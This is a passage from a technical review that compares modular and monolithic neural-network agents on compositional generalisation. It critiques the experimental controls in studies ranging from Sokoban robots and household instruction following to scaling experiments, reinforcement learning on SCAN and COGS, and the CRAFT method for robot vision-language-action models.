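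### How much of the advantage comes from extra information?

The largest advantage for a modular agent comes from a comparison in which it also received much more help. *Beyond Tabula-Rasa* (Karkus, Mirza and colleagues, 2020) studied a robot that solves Sokoban puzzles in a simulated warehouse. It has to push boxes onto targets and can't pull them, so one bad push can make the puzzle impossible.

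The modular agent had three modules. The first turned camera images into a map, the second chose a direction, and the third moved the robot one square in that direction. Each had its own training signal. The map module learned from correct maps supplied by the simulator, and the movement module earned a reward for each completed move. The monolithic agents learned from the puzzle's ordinary rewards, although the researchers did search over network sizes and learning rates for them.

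| Agent | Hard puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Best monolithic agent, camera only | 1.5 |
| Monolithic agent with a view from above | 27.9 |
| Single agent with a view from above, the true map and rewards for reaching the next square | 77.0 |
| Modular agent, camera only | 78.7 |
| Modular agent with the true map | 81.8 |

With only the camera, the modular agent led by about 77 percentage points. When both agents had the true map and intermediate rewards, the gap was about 5 points. The second comparison is still imperfect because the single agent also had a view from above and used a different training algorithm, but it suggests that most of the original advantage came from the map and the extra rewards.

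Karkus and colleagues also compare their agent's success rate with an earlier agent's 9.4%, but note that the two rates aren't directly comparable because the earlier agent had 45 seconds to solve each puzzle and theirs had 240.

Unlike the single agent, the modular agent could also reuse its planner with a different body. The researchers replaced the ball-shaped robot with a four-legged one and trained a new movement module, but kept the old planner. The new robot solved 73.7% of hard puzzles with the true map, even though the planner had never controlled a four-legged body. Karkus and colleagues warn, however, that badly chosen modules could prevent an agent from finding the best solution.

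Results are more mixed for instruction following in household scenes. *Modular Networks for Compositional Instruction Following* (Corona, Fried and colleagues, 2020) used eight modules, one for each type of subgoal, such as going somewhere, picking something up or cleaning it. A controller read the instructions and chose the sequence of modules, getting it exactly right 96% of the time on validation data.

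The table gives average success on individual subgoals, with a penalty for taking a longer path than the demonstration. In the last two rows, the agent had to pick up and place two objects, a type of task the researchers had removed from training.

| Test | Monolithic (%) | Modular (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar rooms | 69 | 68 |
| New rooms | 46 | 57 |
| New type of task, familiar rooms | 29 | 37 |
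| New type of task, new rooms | 13 | 24 |

The modular agent did better whenever the rooms or the type of task was new. But the averages count every type of subgoal equally, and most of the 11-point gain in new rooms came from two of the eight subgoal types. Success rose from 28% to 67% on cleaning and from 42% to 73% on switching things on or off. On the other six, the average gain was only 2.5 points, and success at going to the right place fell from 23% to 14%.

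That drop matters because household tasks require a lot of walking. If attempts are independent, an agent that reaches the right place 14% of the time will do so twice in a row only 2% of the time. When carrying out whole instructions in new rooms, the monolithic agent completed 7.1% of subgoals and the modular one 7.0%, almost the same share. On the new type of task in new rooms, neither completed any.

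Corona and colleagues also trained the modular and monolithic agents differently. They started each module from the trained monolithic network and trained it further, using labels that marked where each subgoal began and ended. Comparing the modular agent with a monolithic network given the same extra training and subgoal labels would show how much the separate modules contributed.

### Separate rewards for competing drives

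An animal has to balance hunger, thirst and other needs that may conflict. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) simulated this problem in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, using a grid with four resources in different places. The agent's four internal levels fell at every step, and it had to keep each one close to 5.

The monolithic agent used one network to estimate the value of each move. The modular agent used four, one for each need, and chose the move with the highest total value. Both agents had about 1.09 million parameters. The researchers tuned the discount factor for the monolithic agent and then used the same value for the modular agent, so any advantage from tuning would have gone to the monolithic agent.

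The modular agent still did better in two ways. It needed almost no random exploration, whereas the monolithic agent did better with a longer initial period of exploration. Halfway through training, the researchers fixed one level at 20, a value neither agent had encountered. The modular agent kept the other three levels stable, while the monolithic agent's control of them deteriorated and did not clearly recover. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* also reports a strong benefit from separate subagents in a variety of environments.

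However, the two agents in the 2022 study had different rewards. If d₁ to d₄ are the distances of the four levels from 5, the monolithic agent's reward was the fall in

D = √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴)

while module i's reward was the fall in dᵢ². Suppose all four distances are 1 and the agent reduces one of them to 0. The monolithic agent's reward is 2 − √3 = 0.27, and the module's reward is 1.

Suppose one level is fixed at 20, so its distance is 15. If that level stays in the formula, the same improvement in another level gives the monolithic agent a reward of 0.002, about 1/120 of what it was before, while the module's reward is still 1. The disturbance may therefore have removed most of the monolithic agent's incentive to look after its other needs. A monolithic agent trained on the sum of the four separate rewards would be a better control.

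### One module for many bodies

In most of the designs above, different modules do different jobs. *One Policy to Control Them All* (Huang, Mordatch and Pathak, 2020) instead reuses the same module for every limb of a simulated walking robot. Each copy receives information about its own limb and exchanges messages with its neighbours, so the same weights can control bodies with different numbers of limbs.

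The researchers trained one policy on several bodies at once, such as variants of a two-legged walker with some limbs removed, and held back 20% of the variants. The modular policy learned to move many bodies on which a monolithic policy did poorly. It also earned high rewards on unseen bodies without further training.

Messages had to travel in both directions, from the limbs to the torso and back. When they travelled in only one direction, the policy learned to control some walkers with four to seven limbs but failed on those with two or three, which have to move differently.

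The advantage disappeared when each policy controlled only one body. The table gives the average reward for a walker after a million training steps, over four runs. The starting limb collects the messages and sends them back.

| Policy | Reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Modular, starting from the torso | 3,215 | 448 |
| Modular, starting from the left foot | 3,710 | 581 |
| Monolithic | 3,593 | 111 |

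These differences are no larger than the variation between runs, so they could be due to chance. Huang and colleagues expected a modular policy to be at a disadvantage here because it has to learn to send useful messages as well as to walk. With only one body to train on, it also can't share what it learns across bodies.

The comparison on many bodies isn't entirely equal either. The monolithic policy received joint measurements padded with zeros and a label identifying the body, while each module received a fuller description of its own limb in a consistent format. This format could explain part of the modular policy's advantage. The tests on unseen bodies compared only different versions of the modular policy, so they show that it generalises but not how much better it does than a monolithic one.

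### Navigation with unreliable senses

The best-controlled comparison of these designs is *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* (Zhang, Pitkow and Angelaki, 2024). In its task, which is based on experiments with macaques, an agent must steer to a target that appears 1 to 4 metres away and vanishes after 0.3 seconds. The agent must stop within 65 centimetres of the target. There are no landmarks, so the agent has to estimate its position from its joystick commands and the apparent motion of the ground.

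The agent consists of an actor, which chooses the movements, and a critic, which estimates their long-term value and is used to train the actor. In the holistic version, each is a single recurrent network. In the modular version, a recurrent module estimates the agent's position, and a second module, without memory, uses that estimate to compute the action or value. In the critic, only the second module receives the current action, so the first can't compute the value by itself.

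Zhang and colleagues gave all the architectures similar numbers of parameters and trained each one eight times. They tested the agents, without further training, on two new tasks: one where the joystick moved the agent up to twice as fast as before, and one where an outside force pushed it off course. Agents with modular critics made smaller errors on both tasks. Training the holistic agent for ten times as long improved it, but it still generalised less well than the modular ones.

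One control critic had the same two modules as the modular critic, but both modules received the current action. It did worse than the modular critic and no better than the critic with one module. The modular critic's advantage therefore came from restricting what each module could compute rather than from the number of modules alone.

The second control varied the noise in training. In the main experiment, the joystick was a less reliable guide to speed than vision, with noise of 0.2 compared with 0.1, measured as a fraction of the maximum speed. The best estimate then gives vision a weight of

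0.2² / (0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.8

and gives the joystick the remaining 0.2. The modular agent learned to rely mainly on vision, as it should. The holistic agent relied more on the joystick.

Suppose the joystick now moves the agent at twice the expected speed, so that vision indicates a speed of 2 and the joystick command indicates 1. An agent that gives vision a weight of 0.8 estimates its speed as 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, which is nearly right. An agent with the opposite weights estimates 1.2 and will probably overshoot the target.

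The modular agent's advantage depends on the test. The holistic agent did better when vision became much noisier than the joystick. For example, with visual noise of 0.9, the typical error in estimated speed is 0.72 for an agent that gives vision a weight of 0.8, but 0.24 for one that gives it a weight of 0.2. Modular agents trained with unreliable vision learned to rely on the joystick and generalised less well to the two new tasks.

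Zhang and colleagues designed the modules around the known relations between position, action and value. Their experiment is strong evidence that the right restrictions help, but like the others, it does not show whether an agent could find those restrictions itself.

### Learned divisions and generated data

In a mixture of experts, a router learns how to divide the work, so studying agents of this kind comes closer to testing whether modules help when nobody specifies the division. The evidence is mixed. In Mittal and colleagues' synthetic-rule experiment, learned routing helped much less than perfect routing.

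A division of the work supplied by people isn't always better, however. In the robot-arm study by Shen and colleagues, experts that learned their own division did better than experts assigned to tasks by hand. Several household tasks share movements, so a division by task may not have matched the skills the robot needed.

The plain mixture in the walking study by Ma and colleagues did well without dividing the work by terrain, so a mixture's success alone doesn't show that a learned division helped.

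Another approach puts the composition in the training data instead of the policy. *Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control* (2025) uses CompoSuite to generate data for combinations missing from the recorded data, so a policy can train on them directly.

Suppose a generator produces correct examples of "slice mushroom" and "fry carrot" for the kitchen robot. Even the routine agent, which stores every command separately, can learn both commands from these examples. Its success on a test of them would show that the generator can recombine actions and foods, even though the policy still could not.

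If the aim is to build a useful robot, it may not matter which part of the system does the composing. To compare a modular policy with a monolithic one, the evaluator should train both on the same generated data and hold back some combinations from the generator's output as well. To test whether the generator benefits from built-in parts, the evaluator can compare it with a monolithic generator of similar size trained on the same data.

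### When modules help

Sorting the comparisons by condition accounts for much of their disagreement.

| Condition | Modules helped | Modules gave little benefit or did harm |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the structure | Designers supplied a suitable division, as in CompoSuite with 224 tasks | The agent had to learn the division, as in the synthetic-rule experiment, where the gains were often small |
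| Number of tasks | 224 CompoSuite tasks: 88% compared with 41% | 56 CompoSuite tasks: 8% compared with 18% |
| Quality of the data | Cloning experts: 88% compared with 73% | IQL on data from an agent still learning: 9% for both |
| Match between modules and task | Navigation tests in which vision was reliable | Navigation tests in which vision was very noisy, and walking with a single body |

The theory of Boopathy and colleagues, in which modules greatly reduce the amount of data a network needs, assumes that every example trains every module. An example from CompoSuite trains only 4 of the 16 modules, which may be why the second row seems to conflict with the theory. Dividing a network gives each part a simpler function to learn, but it can also leave each part with fewer tasks to learn from. With 56 tasks and no expert demonstrations, the second effect was probably larger.

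## Whether large models compose without built-in modules

Built-in modules helped most when designers knew how to divide the task, but for many tasks nobody knows the right division. If a large monolithic network can learn to compose by training on varied data, designers don't need to find that division.

The argument for scale is that the number of tasks grows much faster than the number of parts they are made from, so a network that stores every task separately soon runs out of capacity. Learning the parts and a rule for combining them takes much less capacity. If training tends towards simple solutions, more tasks should therefore make composition more likely.

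Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, argue that larger general-purpose language models will remain unreliable at combining what they know, and propose groups of small specialist models instead. A front-end model would split each request and send the parts to specialists, which engineers could replace one at a time. This is a position paper that relies partly on the theory of Boopathy and colleagues, in which modules reduce the amount of data needed only if they match the structure of the task.

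### Scaling up the tasks and the network

The best evidence that scale can help networks compose comes from Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. They used teacher networks like those of Schug and colleagues, in which each task blends a few modules from a larger set. Choosing three of 16 modules, for example, gives 560 combinations. An ordinary fully connected network received an input and a code for the task, and was trained to predict the teacher's output. They held some combinations out of training and scored the network's predictions on them by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average.

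In one study, researchers increased the number of modules, the number of modules per task, the share of tasks used in training, and the network's width and depth. With enough training tasks, larger networks did better on combinations of modules held out of training, even though they had more room to memorise. The number of training tasks needed for an R² above 0.95 grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. In earlier experiments by Schug and colleagues, only networks built like the teacher network were accurate on new combinations. The two studies differ in how the learner is told about the task, so scale may not be the only reason for the different results.

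The form of the task code made little difference in a large enough network. R² was 1.00 when the code listed the modules or described them in words, and 0.95 to 0.98 when it scrambled this information or consisted only of examples. The researchers also trained networks to choose the best action in a grid world where each task combined up to three of 16 preferences. Accuracy on new combinations was 92% with the simple codes and 82% to 84% with the scrambled ones.

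Redhardt and colleagues also proved that a fully connected network can approximate any such teacher with a number of neurons that grows only linearly with the number of modules. The difficulty is that the teacher multiplies the amount of each module by the input, while the learner's neurons can only add signals and cut off negative values. The proof gets round this with the identity

xy = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²] / 4

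which leaves only squares to compute. A network can approximate the curve of x² with straight segments, each of which takes about one neuron. Between 0 and 1, ten equal segments keep the error below 0.003. The theorem shows that a compact solution exists, but not that training will find it.

Larger networks learned to compose only when the training tasks covered the modules well. The networks did worse if training left out a module or failed to connect the modules, which breaks the first two conditions in the theorem of Schug and colleagues. A larger network can't make up for either. Having a few very common modules did no harm, but success dropped noticeably if a few were very rare. A network can memorise the few tasks that contain a rare module without learning what the module does in other tasks.

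In the networks that generalised, a linear readout could recover the amount of each module from the hidden activity. This fits the evidence from removal tests that a monolithic network's parts can be directions in its activity. In the networks that failed to generalise, this information faded in the deeper layers, even when the task code explicitly listed the modules.

All these tasks were synthetic, so the researchers knew every module and could check the coverage. Nobody has a complete list of modules for a household robot or a language model.

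### More data or more varied data?

"More data" can mean more examples of the same combinations or more combinations. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, varied the two separately. Their networks had to identify two properties of an image, such as colour and shape, after training on only some of the pairs. With ten colours and ten shapes, for example, training on two pairs for each value covers 20 of the 100 pairs. Adding images of the same pairs did not improve accuracy on the unseen pairs, but adding new values and pairs did.

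They also proved that two pairs per value are enough for perfect generalisation if the network's codes are exactly additive. But their networks developed additive codes only after highly varied training, so the proof doesn't remove the need for variety. Large pretrained image models did better than chance on new pairs but were far from perfect, even though the researchers gave them an advantage by using the test images to choose the best version of each model.

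*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) found a similar dependence on variety in a robot trained on commands that combined a verb, an adjective and a noun. Success on untrained commands fell from 85.1% to 29% when the vocabulary shrank from six verbs, six adjectives and five nouns to four, four and three, while success on trained commands stayed high. The robot always trained on a third of the possible commands, which was 60 with the large vocabulary and 16 with the small one. The drop could therefore be due to the smaller number of trained commands as well as the smaller vocabulary.

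The amount of data needed can also grow quickly. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) analyses tasks with two steps, where the result of the first is an input to the second. If there are n possible tokens, the number of training examples has to grow roughly as n^c, where

c = 2.5 − 0.5/k

and k measures how much evidence the learner needs before it treats two parts of an input as interchangeable. For k = 2, c is 2.25, so doubling the number of tokens multiplies the data requirement by about 4.8. In an experiment with 50 tokens, accuracy jumped from failure to complete success at about 20,000 examples. The paper concludes that this growth depends mainly on the data rather than on the size or architecture of the model.

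### Rewarding the whole answer

Early results gave little evidence that size alone enables language models to compose. *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (Qiu, Shaw and colleagues, 2022) tested models with up to 540 billion parameters on translating sentences into formal expressions. According to *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023), larger models generally did no better on new combinations after fine-tuning, and sometimes did worse. Models that were given examples in the prompt instead of being fine-tuned improved with size, but smaller fine-tuned models still beat them.

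Later work suggests that part of the problem was the training method. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to predict the correct answer one token at a time. In the reinforcement learning runs, the model wrote eight complete answers to each question and received a reward of 1 for each exact match and 0 for anything else. Training then made an answer more or less likely according to

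advantage = (reward − average reward of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight rewards

If two of the eight answers are correct, the advantage is 1.73 for each of those two and −0.58 for each of the others. If all eight are wrong, none has an advantage over the others. Fu and Liu found that training from scratch was unstable, so they started reinforcement learning from a model that already had some fine-tuning.

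The table gives the percentage of exact matches on new combinations for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. On COGS, the models must output the meaning of a sentence in logical form, and on GeoQuery and CFQ they must output database queries.

| Test | Llama, fine-tuning | Llama, reinforcement | Qwen, fine-tuning | Qwen, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer outputs | 11.9 | 18.5 | 18.4 | 22.7 |
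| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0 | 71.5 | 78.1 | 79.1 |
| COGS | 81.1 | 83.9 | 82.1 | 83.2 |
| GeoQuery, new templates | 50.4 | 52.5 | 73.7 | 75.3 |
| GeoQuery, longer outputs | 43.2 | 45.9 | 28.2 | 32.1 |
| CFQ, average | 81.1 | 83.1 | 78.7 | 80.5 |

Reinforcement learning did better in every row, by 1 to 7 points. The largest gains were on longer SCAN outputs, but both models still got more than three quarters of those wrong. A more detailed reward that gave partial credit for correct parts and correct structure worked about as well overall.

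Fu and Liu propose that supervised fine-tuning overfits the combinations that are frequent in training. To test this, they counted how often the three-token sequences in each model's wrong answers occurred in the training data, leaving out sequences that belonged in the correct answer. The fine-tuned models' mistakes contained more of the common sequences than the other models' mistakes did. This supports the explanation, but the two kinds of model made mistakes on different questions, so comparing their answers to the same questions would be a stronger test.

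The advantage of reinforcement learning almost disappeared when the models had ten attempts at each question. On the longer SCAN outputs, the first attempt was right 11.0% of the time after fine-tuning and 18.6% after reinforcement learning, but at least one of ten attempts was right 23.8% of the time after either. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have made the models more likely to choose combinations they could already produce, without adding many new ones. The reinforcement learning models also had an extra stage of training, so a useful control would be to extend fine-tuning by the same amount. Both base models are small and date from 2024, so their scores don't indicate what the largest current models can do.

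### Robots that fall back on familiar combinations

Vision-language-action models are built on large pretrained networks, so they can be used to test whether pretraining teaches a robot to recombine its skills. Yang and colleagues found that it often doesn't. The four published models they tested succeeded on 89% to 97% of familiar object–target pairs but did much worse on new ones. π0 succeeded on 3% of the new pairs, π0.5, a later model in the same family, on 51%, and the other two on 20% and 2%. Yang and colleagues cite similar failures from other studies, including one by Xie and colleagues on new combinations of learned skills and one by Fang and colleagues on robots that follow the scene instead of the instruction.

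π0.5 may be relying on a visual shortcut. In training, the camera image often reveals the robot's task, so the model can do well without using the instruction. Given an empty instruction, it turned on the stove in one trial and put a bowl on a plate in another, both of which were training tasks.

Their remedy, called CRAFT, changes both the network and its training:

1. A separate vision-language model marks where each demonstration switches from one skill to the next, such as from picking to placing.
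2. The robot's network forms two representations. One is for the skill it needs now and draws on the image and the instruction, while the other is for the scene and draws on the image alone.
3. Training makes the skill representation interchangeable between demonstrations of the same skill.
4. Training also pairs an image with a changed instruction that names an undemonstrated combination. The resulting skill representation then has to predict the correct actions in a real demonstration of the required skill.

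For example, an image might show the robot carrying a blue cube to the blue plate, while the changed instruction names the green plate. No demonstration shows a blue cube going to the green plate, but one shows a green cube going there. Training combines the scene and actions from the green-cube demonstration with the skill representation from the changed instruction.

The table gives success on undemonstrated combinations in simulation, after ordinary fine-tuning of all weights and after CRAFT. The two-skill tasks consisted of picking up a cube and placing it on a plate, with 4 of 16 combinations demonstrated. The three-skill tasks added pressing a button, with 2 of 8 combinations demonstrated.

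| Model | Two skills, ordinary (%) | Two skills, CRAFT (%) | Three skills, ordinary (%) | Three skills, CRAFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 8.4 | 84.2 | 0.7 | 62.6 |
| π0 | 2.8 | 64.3 | 0.3 | 40.7 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 1.1 | 72.1 | 1.1 | 31.9 |

Success on demonstrated combinations stayed at 94% or higher. On the physical robot described earlier, CRAFT raised success on new combinations from 9 to 43 of 60 trials. Other alternatives to CRAFT sometimes outperformed ordinary fine-tuning of all weights. On the two-skill tasks, π0.5 reached 46.3% with LoRA, and 66.5% with LoRA plus a method that strengthens the influence of the instruction.

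CRAFT gives some support to both sides of the argument about modules. Its architecture separates skill from scene, but this did little by itself. With ordinary training, success on new two-skill combinations was only 1.9% for π0.5 and 3.8% for GR00T. The extra training produced most of the improvement, although it needs the separation to combine a skill from one example with a scene from another.

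There is also direct evidence of reuse. Replacing π0.5's skill representation with one from another demonstration of the same skill changed the predicted actions by only 4.0% on average. Substituting a representation of a different skill changed them much more.

Two features of the experiment probably make the results look better than they would on entirely new tasks. First, the changed instructions in training named the same combinations that the researchers later tested. The robot never saw those tasks performed, but the test doesn't show how it would handle a combination that wasn't in the training instructions. Second, the researchers chose the best of six saved versions of each model by its success on the test combinations. They did this for every method, so it is a bigger problem for the absolute scores than for the comparison between methods.

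Success rates also varied widely between combinations, which the averages don't show. With CRAFT, π0.5 put the red cube on the green plate in 90.7% of trials, while GR00T did so in 30.7%. Most of GR00T's success on new three-skill tasks came from two of the six combinations.

### Does composition need a particular depth and wiring?

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* that scale can hinder composition. They trained small networks to draw a picture, such as a skull, by predicting the colour at each position. Earlier researchers had evolved networks that drew the same pictures, with people choosing which pictures to breed from. The evolved networks had clear, reusable features, while the networks trained by gradient descent had tangled ones.

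Do and colleagues removed neurons whose activity nearly duplicated that of another neuron in the same layer, then continued training. In one network this reduced the number of weights from 5,477 to 343, and the remaining features looked more orderly. Other pruning methods that kept the same number of weights didn't make the features look more orderly. They also varied the network's depth by up to three layers in either direction. For each picture, their compositional score peaked at a different depth and fell quickly on both sides.

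To compute the score, the researchers slightly changed one weight at a time and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed, for example, a skull. The score is the share of weights for which the model answered yes, so 300 out of 343 gives 0.87.

This measures how robust the picture is, not whether the network is built from parts. A weight that does nothing counts as compositional, so a network that had memorised the skull with plenty of redundancy could score 1. A low score is ambiguous too. Three standard pruning methods scored exactly 0 on every picture, as we would expect if their networks didn't draw a recognisable picture to begin with. The answers may also depend on the choice of judge, the wording of the question and the size of the change. Do and colleagues accept that the measure is imperfect but say that its rankings agree with what they see in the networks' features.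 Ratings from people who didn't know which network had drawn each picture would be a better check on the judge, but they still wouldn't test composition, because a network that draws only one picture has no new combinations to try.

A second experiment, which did not need a judge, trained small networks to add up three striped patterns. The researchers counted a network as compositional if each of its first-layer neurons tracked mainly one pattern. Such networks were most common at a width of six neurons and became rarer as the width grew. But this criterion would miss networks that represent each pattern across many neurons, and training included all eight combinations of the patterns, which left no new combinations to test.

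The theory offered for the narrow range also has a problem. It bounds the share of low-error solutions that are compositional, for a network with L layers of W neurons and a task with P parts:

share ≤ W! / [(W − P)! × W^(PL)]

In the theory, the best size for three parts is six neurons and two layers. Do and colleagues say that training at this size has to find a compositional solution because there is essentially no other kind. But the bound on the share of compositional solutions at this size is 120/46,656, or 0.26%, so nearly all solutions would be non-compositional.

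The results therefore don't conflict with those of Redhardt and colleagues, whose larger networks did better on combinations that were not in their training data. The spread-parts agent shows that a network can combine its knowledge correctly without a separate neuron for each part.

### Keeping skills outside the weights

An agent can also keep what it has learned in a library of programs or written instructions. A language model reads the request, looks up the relevant entries and runs or follows them. An engineer can read, correct or delete a single entry without retraining the model.

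Whether the library is compositional depends on how its entries are written. If the kitchen robot's library has one entry for slicing that sets the speed to 30 and another that lists the right grip for each food, the robot can slice a mushroom on its first attempt. If the library instead has a separate entry for each trained command, the robot works like the routine agent, except that its routines are written down.

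A library also helps only if the model finds the right entry and uses it. An evaluator could test this by giving the same model the same new tasks under several conditions:

- With an empty library, to find out what the model can do without stored skills.
- With an equally long library of irrelevant skills, to check whether any extra text helps.
- With raw records of earlier attempts, to check whether turning them into skills adds anything.
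- With one entry changed, such as a slicing speed of 34 instead of 30, to see whether the robot's behaviour follows the entry.

The evaluator should also count the computation spent on writing the library, because an agent without one could have used it for further attempts.

A correct plan helps little if the skills it uses work only in familiar situations. Yang and colleagues tested a related design that kept the skills in the network's weights but used a fixed rule outside the network to run them in the right order. They trained each model on separate segments of the demonstrations, such as picking or placing, and the rule used the state of the gripper to decide when to start the next skill. On new two-skill combinations, this succeeded in 26% of trials with π0.5 and 13% with each of the other two models. On new three-skill combinations, no model exceeded 6%. Success was probably low because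 the second skill had to start from an unfamiliar situation.
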